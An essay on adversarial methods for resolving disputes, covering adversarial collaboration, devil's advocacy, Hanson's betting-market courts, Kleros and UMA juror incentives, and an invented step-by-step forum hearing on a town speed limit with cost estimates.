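Adversarial collaboration doesn't always end in agreement. Supporters of two theories of consciousness agreed on predictions that other laboratories then tested on 256 people. The results, published in *Nature* in 2025, contradicted important predictions of both theories, but neither group gave up its theory. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a similar project in 2023 with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause a catastrophe for humanity by 2100. They spent about two months discussing the question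 and looking for the points that their disagreement depended on. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptical group's rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. This fits Alexander's explanation of why people disagree about AI.

Adversarial collaboration produces new evidence aimed at the exact point in dispute, which courts mostly don't do. The homeowner and the builder could agree on who would pay if a test pipe backed up, then lay one at the correct slope and pump in as much water as the storm had delivered. But like double crux, adversarial collaboration needs two people who want to know the answer. The successful examples come from researchers who volunteered, so they don't show what would happen with people who were forced to take part.

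### Why people might need an organised opponent

In *Political Deliberation & the Adversarial Principle* (2017), the French political theorist Bernard Manin defends opposition but accepts that politics differs from a trial in two ways. A judge always faces two opposed parties, whereas a country may have a dozen possible policies, some of which go well together. A judge also has no stake in the case, while citizens are deciding their own affairs, so they can't be asked to hear both sides just because they are supposed to be impartial.

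Manin still thinks opposition is worth organising, because free speech and a varied membership will not produce it on their own. Suppose members of an assembly come from every background but all fear the same danger, and someone proposes more powers for the police. Each member may think of a different reason to agree. Nobody has the job of asking what could go wrong, and members with doubts may keep quiet because they want to be liked. Manin cites research showing that groups mostly discuss what all their members already know, and give extra attention to information that supports the majority. Cooperative discussion could have this problem without anyone noticing.

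Ancient Athens elected five citizens to defend the existing laws whenever someone proposed to replace them. The Catholic Church similarly used to require a devil's advocate to argue against making someone a saint. Manin stresses that the Church required this opposition rather than merely permitting it.

He also argues that opposed debates bring together people who otherwise talk only to those who agree with them. In his view, such debates reduce a complicated problem to a choice ordinary citizens can follow, such as whether to cut a government's deficit now or later. They also show respect for the losing minority, who will at least have heard the reasons for the decision and made the majority listen to their own.

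The strongest of these arguments is that somebody must have the job of objecting, but Manin's own evidence raises a difficulty. In one experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same mixed evidence, and both groups became more certain of their views. The student debaters also barely moved closer together after an hour. Hearing the other side is therefore not enough for people who have made up their minds. Opposition is more likely to help an undecided audience, which is roughly the role Manin gives the Athenian assembly, where speakers addressed the assembly rather than each other.

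Simplifying a choice can also mislead. If the best policy is a mixture, speakers debating two extremes may never mention it. Manin would limit each debate to one question and separate it from elections. Speakers could defend their own interests, but only if they declared them and the interests concerned the policy itself. He wants foundations and research institutes to organise such debates voluntarily. He says that from 1927 to 1987 American broadcasters had to present opposing views on controversial subjects. Some avoided those subjects altogether for fear of being sued, and the question of what counted as an opposing view repeatedly went to court.

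### Judging other people's arguments

Opposition may help even someone thinking alone. According to *Inquisitive vs. adversarial rationality*, a person who wants to know who is right should usually judge the arguments others have already made rather than invent new ones. People who look for evidence themselves tend to find whatever suits their biases, just as Fuller thought a lone investigator would. Evidence selected by someone else is less likely to be wrong in exactly the way that appeals to them. The essay compares the problem to an AI model that is good at recognising photographs of cats but generates something like noise when asked for the perfect cat. On this view, anyone who holds a belief mainly for reasons that few other people know about is probably wrong.

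One reader found that judging a claim by the best sources its supporters present saved a lot of time. If those sources turn out to be weak, that is evidence against the claim, and there is no need to read everything else. But this works only if the supporters really did present their best sources, so the same reader worried that people online have little to gain by doing so.

The essay is less convincing about courts. It says a huge body of evidence shows that judges who investigate are more biased, but it cites none, and experiments comparing the two procedures gave mixed results. Another reader replied that German judges routinely investigate the facts, and that this can save money by focusing on the questions that matter. The advice would also have discouraged Marshall and Warren, because very few people at first knew their reasons for blaming a bacterium for ulcers. It suits someone choosing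 between existing answers better than someone doing original research.

### Arguing for a side you think is wrong

If every side needs an advocate, some people will have to argue for things they don't believe. Huemer (2017), in *Devil's Advocates*, thinks this is often immoral. His example is a woman whose friend confesses to six murders and asks her where to hide the latest body. Nearly everyone agrees that she must not help him, and helping him for money would be worse. Huemer asks why a lawyer may then try to free a client they know is guilty of a serious crime. He argues that being part of a lawyer's job doesn't justify this, just as being part of a hit man's job doesn't justify killing people. He applies the same reasoning to civil lawyers, such as one who defends a builder against a debt the lawyer knows the builder owes.

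Huemer considers several defences of lawyers who fight for guilty clients. One is that lawyers can never be certain a client is guilty, but nobody else needs certainty before refusing to help a murderer. Another is that the system will reach the right result anyway, but lawyers can't rely on this, because they may know of evidence that the other side lacks or be better at persuading a jury. Others argue that the legal system works best if every lawyer follows the rule of fighting for the client. Huemer doubts that a rule's general benefits oblige someone to follow it when doing so causes harm.

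The writer Isaac King replied in *In Defense of Lawyers Playing Their Part* that lawyers who hold back are in effect deciding the case themselves. If enough of them refused an unpopular defendant, that person would be found guilty without a trial. Clients would also stop telling their lawyers anything that looked bad, even when they were innocent and needed help explaining it. If courts told lawyers to be impartial, dishonest lawyers would gain an advantage over the honest ones who obeyed. King prefers to let both sides be as partisan as they like, so that two equally skilled lawyers give the jury a fair overall picture.

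King's best point is that an adjudicator who hears a full argument is better placed to decide than a lawyer who stops it early. His assumption that the advocates are equally skilled is weaker, and he admits it is unfair that rich clients can buy better lawyers. Even equally skilled advocates can leave a distorted picture, as they did in the experiment with law students, where those with weak cases searched harder.

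His defence also depends on everyone knowing what an advocate is. Jurors expect the builder's lawyer to favour the builder. Forum readers usually assume that people believe what they post, so arguing for a view you secretly reject deceives them. A forum can avoid this by labelling assigned advocates, and it can let them refuse to make any claim they know to be false. Unlike an accused person, a theory about drains has no right to a defence, so if nobody can honestly argue for it, participants can tell the adjudicator that.

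## How could a disputed question be heard online, step by step?

A forum that labels its advocates still has to find them, give them a reason to work hard and choose someone to judge them. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed using prizes and betting markets for much of this. Other designers rely on volunteers, random juries or deposits. Kleros, an online service that uses deposits, has decided more than a thousand real disputes.

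### Hanson's court for any topic

Hanson wants to help people whose views are unpopular but correct. Few outsiders have a reason to study an unorthodox claim in detail, so most dismiss it because everyone else does. He suggests a court that would examine any claim for a fee. One team would argue for the claim, another against it, and a jury would decide. If the court had a reputation for fairness, a surprising verdict might persuade people who would never have read the arguments.

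Most of the fee goes to the winning advocate as a prize. People who want to argue a side put their names forward, and traders bet on how likely each is to win. The court then picks the candidates with the best odds. A trader who knows that one candidate is a careful researcher can profit from it, so the court doesn't have to assess the candidates' skills itself. But because traders are predicting who will win, they would also favour a skilled manipulator who doesn't help the jury find the truth. A small hearing might attract so few traders that a candidate could improve his own odds by betting a few hundred dollars on himself.

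The prize needs a further adjustment when one side is much more likely to win. Suppose traders give a claim a 20% chance of winning and the prize is $10,000. The advocate for the claim can expect $2,000 on average and the opponent $8,000, so good advocates may not want to argue for the claim. Hanson would have the court bet the prize money on the verdict. If it bets $5,000 on each side at the market's odds, it collects $25,000 if the claim wins and $6,250 if it loses. The winning advocate gets whatever the court collects, so each advocate can expect $5,000 on average.

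This makes the two jobs equally attractive, but it gives the advocate for the claim more reason to work. Raising the chance of winning by 10 percentage points is worth $2,500 to that advocate and only $625 to the opponent. In the experiment with law students, extra effort by the weaker side made its case look stronger than it was. The court could avoid this imbalance by paying each advocate a fixed fee for taking part and offering both the same prize.

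Someone with only $1,000 could buy a 2% chance of a $50,000 hearing. Traders would bet beforehand on what the jury would decide if the hearing took place. If they gave the claim a 30% chance of winning when most people thought it absurd, that estimate would be useful even if the hearing never happened.

Hanson would choose jurors with an app that ranks people's standing, ideally on the topic in question. He would pay them partly with a bet that a later jury, randomly convened and working for a larger prize, would agree with them. This rewards careful reading if the jurors expect the later jury to read carefully too. But suppose a juror thinks, after hearing the evidence, that a claim is 70% likely to be true. Because the claim sounds odd, she sees only a 40% chance that the later jury will accept it. With a $200 bonus for agreement, she can expect $80 if she accepts the claim and $120 if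 she rejects it. Jurors who reasoned this way would reject claims that sound odd but are probably true, which are the claims Hanson's court is meant to rescue.

### What Kleros shows about paying jurors to agree

Kleros already pays jurors for agreeing with each other, rather than with a later jury. People who want to serve deposit digital tokens, and a program draws jurors at random, favouring those with larger deposits. The jurors read the evidence and vote in secret. Those in the majority share the fees and the deposits that the minority loses. *Decentralized justice* (Ast, George and colleagues, 2023), a review written mostly by Kleros staff, reports more than 1,500 completed disputes. Some were about public facts, such as the number of COVID-19 deaths in the United States and the winner of the 2020 presidential election.

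The payment rule is based on an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, that people who can't communicate can still coordinate on an answer that stands out. Two people trying to find each other in New York might both go to Times Square at noon. Kleros relies on the truth standing out in the same way, so that each juror votes for it because she expects the others to.

Eidenmüller and Hochgürtel (2026) reply in *Guessing Is Not Judging* that if the right answer were obvious, the parties would probably have settled. Jurors who believe that most of the others share a prejudice will gain by voting in line with it, whether or not they share it. The Kleros team had argued earlier, in reply to another critic, that jurors who have evidence and rules to apply can usually tell which option is fairer.

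Caragiannis and Schwartzbach (2022), in *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors*, worked out when such payments lead to careful votes. In one of their examples, a well-informed juror who does *x* units of work finds the right answer with probability 1 − e^(−*x*)/2, so with no work she is right half the time. Suppose each unit costs her $10 of effort, and voting for the truth pays her *G* dollars more on average than voting against it. If *G* is above 20, she does best to work until her chance of being right is:

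1 − 10/*G*

A difference of $40 buys 75% accuracy and a difference of $100 buys 90%. At $20 or less, she guesses.

But *G* depends on the other jurors. If they are all guessing, knowing the truth doesn't help her match them, so *G* is zero and she should guess too. A jury of guessers therefore remains possible under any payment rule of this kind. For every equilibrium in which the jury is probably right, there is also one in which it is wrong with the same probability, because a juror who expects the others to vote against the evidence should do the same. In Caragiannis and Schwartzbach's simulations, juries still reached the right answer when most jurors were well informed and the payments were set well.

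A laboratory experiment gave worse results. In *Truth by Consensus* (Camera, Garratt and Monnet, 2024), 120 students saw pictures of a coin and reported heads or tails, and the majority's report became the official result. In the main part of the experiment, each student had an assigned side of the coin and earned more if the official result matched it. When most of a group could gain from a false report, the official result was correct between 0% and 25% of the time. Adding a $1 reward for voting with the majority made the results worse. Unlike proper jurors, these students had a stake in the answer. But Kleros jurors are anonymous, so nobody can check whether they have a stake, and a party could use a second account to become a juror in their own case.

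Paying jurors to agree with the majority also makes an unusual bribe possible. Suppose jurors get $10 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. A briber promises $11 to anyone who votes for the builder, payable only if the builder loses. A vote for the builder now earns $10 if he wins and $11 if he loses, while a vote for the homeowner earns nothing if the builder wins and $10 if he loses. If every juror sees this, the builder wins and the briber pays nothing. Ast and colleagues say that giving the minority's deposits to the majority, as Kleros does, makes this attack much more expensive.

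None of this shows how often Kleros is wrong. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) reported that nobody had studied its error rate, and the early tests that Ast and colleagues describe measured its resistance to attacks. Kleros is good evidence that strangers will decide disputes for modest fees (about $250 per dispute up to November 2020), but it isn't good evidence that paying them to agree leads them to the truth.

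The betting site Polymarket settles disputed results by a vote among holders of a token called UMA. Holders with more tokens get more votes, and those who vote with the minority lose money. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of such markets, five accounts controlled 45.6% of the votes. In March 2025, one person with about a quarter of the votes changed the result of a $7 million market (Schuh, *Accord*, 2026). *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) found that the best of five AI models agreed with UMA's final ruling on 89.6% of 259 disputed questions. That shows the rulings are predictable, but the voters and the model could both be wrong about the same question.

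Schuh's own design is closer to Hanson's. It compares each juror's vote with the final ruling after any appeals, and each appeal enlarges the jury, from 3 people to as many as 31. But it pays the later jurors, too, for agreement. In his example, three jurors decide a $2,000 dispute for a basic fee of about $5 each. At the $50 an hour the Rootclaim debate's judges earned, the fee covers six minutes of reading. If the deposits are also in dollars, a juror who votes against the final ruling loses $200, so predicting that ruling matters far more to her than the fee.

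A forum could instead pay jurors a flat fee and require written reasons. It could also include some questions whose answers the organisers already know, and invite back the jurors who do well on them.

### Courts for nicknames, threads and politics

Hanson's *Nickname Court* is a much smaller proposal, meant to replace the rush to judgment in gossip. Someone who wants a class to call a boy "Stinky Stu" has to formally propose the name and commit to arguing for it. Stu gets notice and can oppose it. A random jury of classmates hears both sides, and if they approve the name, using it becomes more acceptable. Stu can bring a new case later if things change. Hanson thinks social media users could handle accusations of racism in a similar way.

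One reader objected that an official ruling would make a cruel name hurt more. The jurors would also know Stu already, and some may have been laughing at him for weeks. The procedure is the more useful part of the idea, because the accuser has to defend the accusation and the accused can have the ruling reconsidered. Hanson would like similar courts for radical social reforms, but says he doesn't know how to make anyone care about their rulings.

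Members of an online discussion forum have suggested juries for threads that turn into fights. The forum would pick users at random and perhaps pay them, as ancient Athens did. The jurors would promise not to read other threads about the dispute until they had decided, and the people in the dispute would agree not to post elsewhere. One member suggested hiding the hearing until it was over, while another thought people would trust it only if they could watch. Publishing everything afterwards would partly satisfy both. Nobody can enforce the jurors' promise, so it would help to ask them at the end what else they had read.

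In *Who Wants Stricter Rules?*, the writer Sarah Constantin proposes a way to deal with people who refuse to take part. A professional association would publish a list of its members and remove anyone who didn't cooperate with a properly run investigation of research misconduct. Anyone could start an investigation, jurors would come from outside the profession, and the transcripts would be public. The threat of removal works only if researchers value being on the list.

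Stephanie Reger's *Valuing A Space Between* has the most detailed staffing plan. A liberal team and a conservative team write opposing papers on a policy, a neutral panel manages the exchange, and a fourth group presents arguments that neither team makes. Team members need research skills but not expertise, and interns could be assigned sides at random. The teams outline the issues before doing detailed research. They put their sources in a shared evidence bank, where each team can challenge the reliability of the other's sources but not the opinions in them. After a hearing, they revise their papers and publish them together.

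In her climate example, both teams start by supporting more wind and solar power, one because of climate change and the other for energy independence. They can then argue about how fast to build it and at what cost.

Reger deliberately stops before a verdict. She thinks people can judge for themselves, and that mediators who take a position look less impartial. This avoids the need to find judges everyone trusts, but it gives little help to readers without time to compare two long papers. A forum could publish the papers along with several judges' estimates, which readers could ignore.

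### An invented hearing about a speed limit

The following example combines parts of these designs. The road, people and figures are invented. Ana writes on a town forum that the new 20 mph limit on Mill Road "works". Ben calls it useless. They agree to a hearing with three judges and a referee who runs the procedure.

**Fixing the claim.** The referee helps them write the claim as one sentence: "The limit cut injury crashes on Mill Road by at least 15% in its first two years, compared with what would have happened without it." An injury crash means one in the police records. The sentence works like a numbered allegation in a court pleading, except that both sides have to accept the wording, because nobody can force Ben to answer a claim he thinks is slanted. They leave whether fewer crashes would justify slower journeys for another discussion.

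Polymarket didn't define "suit" when it took bets on whether Ukraine's president would wear one. Bettors traded more than $200 million, then argued about whether his dark jacket and trousers counted. But even good wording won't prevent every dispute. When Wen and colleagues asked AI models to predict from the rules alone which questions people would dispute, the best model was right only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The referee can therefore correct the wording later if both sides agree.

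**Listing what both accept.** Each side ranks its main factual statements by importance, and the other accepts or challenges them. Arthur Kantrowitz and the engineer Eric Drexler proposed this method, according to Constantin. In Kantrowitz's Berkeley hearing on Love Canal, the opponents agreed on eleven statements. Ana and Ben accept that police recorded 28 injury crashes in the two years before the limit and 17 in the two years after, and that the road's layout did not change. These are admissions, like those in a builder's answer to a complaint. But if Ben ignores a statement, the referee records it as unanswered, not admitted.

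**Exchanging sources.** Both sides put their sources in a shared folder and sign a statement that they have included anything they know of that hurts their own case. Ana would rather not mention an older council report showing 80 crashes in the previous eight years, an average of 20 every two years, but she posts it. This step works like disclosure in court, except that nobody has a court's power to search for hidden documents. If Ana had hidden the report and someone had found it, she would have lost a $100 deposit and the referee would have publicly said that she hid it.

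**Numbering and excluding evidence.** Each side can list up to ten numbered items. The other side can object that nobody can open an item's source, that the item is irrelevant to the claim, or that it repeats another item. Courts have many more grounds for exclusion. The referee excludes Ana's poll of residents who feel safer, because the claim is about crashes. Ben objects to a traffic count because campaigners made it, but the referee keeps it because the judges can allow for bias. The referee publishes each ruling, and the judges agree not to look at excluded items until they have decided.

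**Opening and replying.** Ana and Ben post 800-word openings at the same time. Three days later they post 400-word replies, which may only answer the other's opening. Parties in court speak in turn, but Ana and Ben post simultaneously so that neither gets the last word.

In her opening, Ana says that crashes fell by 39%, from 28 to 17. Ben says in his that the council chose Mill Road after two unusually bad years, so crashes would probably have fallen anyway. He starts from the long-run average of 20 and subtracts 5%, the fall in crashes in the rest of the town. That gives 19 expected crashes without the limit, so 17 is not much of an improvement. Ana replies that a housing estate has since opened and that traffic is 25% above the level in those earlier years, according to the count already on her list. That raises the expected number to about 24.

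**Answering the judges' questions.** Ben hasn't yet been able to answer the point about the estate. One judge asks both of them whether 25% more traffic should mean 25% more crashes. Ben says most of the extra cars sit in slow queues at rush hour. Ana admits she doesn't know how many crashes they cause. If the extra traffic raised crashes by half as much as she assumed, the expected number would be about 21. The judges' questions replace cross-examination. They come from inquisitorial procedure, except that here both sides can answer every question and explain their answers.

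**Giving a probability.** Each judge writes down an estimate before seeing the others'. As a rough check, one compares two possibilities: the limit cut crashes by 30%, or it made no difference. If crashes happen independently and *b* is the number expected without the limit, the likelihood ratio for 17 crashes is:

0.7¹⁷ × e^(0.3*b*)

| Crashes expected without the limit | Where the number comes from | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a 30% cut, starting from 50% |
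|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | Ana's opening | 10.3 | 91% |
| 24 | Ana's reply | 3.1 | 76% |
| 21 | The judge's question | 1.3 | 56% |
| 19 | Ben's opening | 0.7 | 41% |

The crash figures looked like strong evidence in Ana's opening, but after the exchange they are weak evidence that could point either way. The judges put the claim's probability at 50%, 60% and 65%, and the forum publishes all three figures with the judges' reasons. A civil court with the same median, 60%, would simply have declared Ana the winner.

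**Reopening.** The judges say in advance that either two more years of police records or proof that one of the main figures was wrong by more than 10% would justify another hearing. A court would normally refuse new evidence after a year. The online process has no deadline, but whoever asks for a new hearing has to say which of the judges' reasons the evidence would change.

### What it would cost

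The hours below are rough estimates. The small version is the Mill Road hearing, with three judges. The large version would cover lower limits across a whole region, with two paid teams and five judges.

| Work | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing the claim and the agreed facts | 5 hours | 60 hours |
| Finding and listing sources | 10 | 260 |
| Deciding objections | 1 | 20 |
| Writing openings and replies | 6 | 80 |
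| Judging, including questions and reasons | 9 | 300 |
| Total | 31 hours | 720 hours |
| Cost at $50 an hour | $1,550 | $36,000 |

The small hearing would take about three weeks. If Ana and Ben worked for free, the referee and judges would cost about $650. The large hearing would take several months, and hiring specialists at $100 an hour would double its cost to $72,000. That estimate allows 60 hours per judge, but Rootclaim's judges each spent about 100 hours on the origin of COVID-19, so a question of that size would cost more.

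A council deciding whether to spend $2 million on new limits could reasonably pay for the large version. Most forum arguments don't justify even 31 hours, and many people wouldn't want a hearing at all. UMA filters disputes by accepting a statement unless someone puts down money to challenge it. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), only about 1.5% of statements are challenged. A forum could hold a hearing only when someone pays a deposit to contest a claim. The deposit should be small, or wrong claims will stand because nobody can afford to challenge them.

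| Copy from courts | Alter | Leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered claims that the other side accepts or denies | Disclosure becomes a signed statement backed by a deposit | Default judgment against someone who doesn't answer |
| Replies that only answer the other side | The judges ask the questions, and both sides can answer | Lawyer-client privilege |
| No private contact between a judge and one side | Judges give a probability instead of naming a winner | The ban on mentioning later repairs or settlement offers |
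| Written reasons based on the record | New evidence can reopen the question at any time | Verdicts without reasons |
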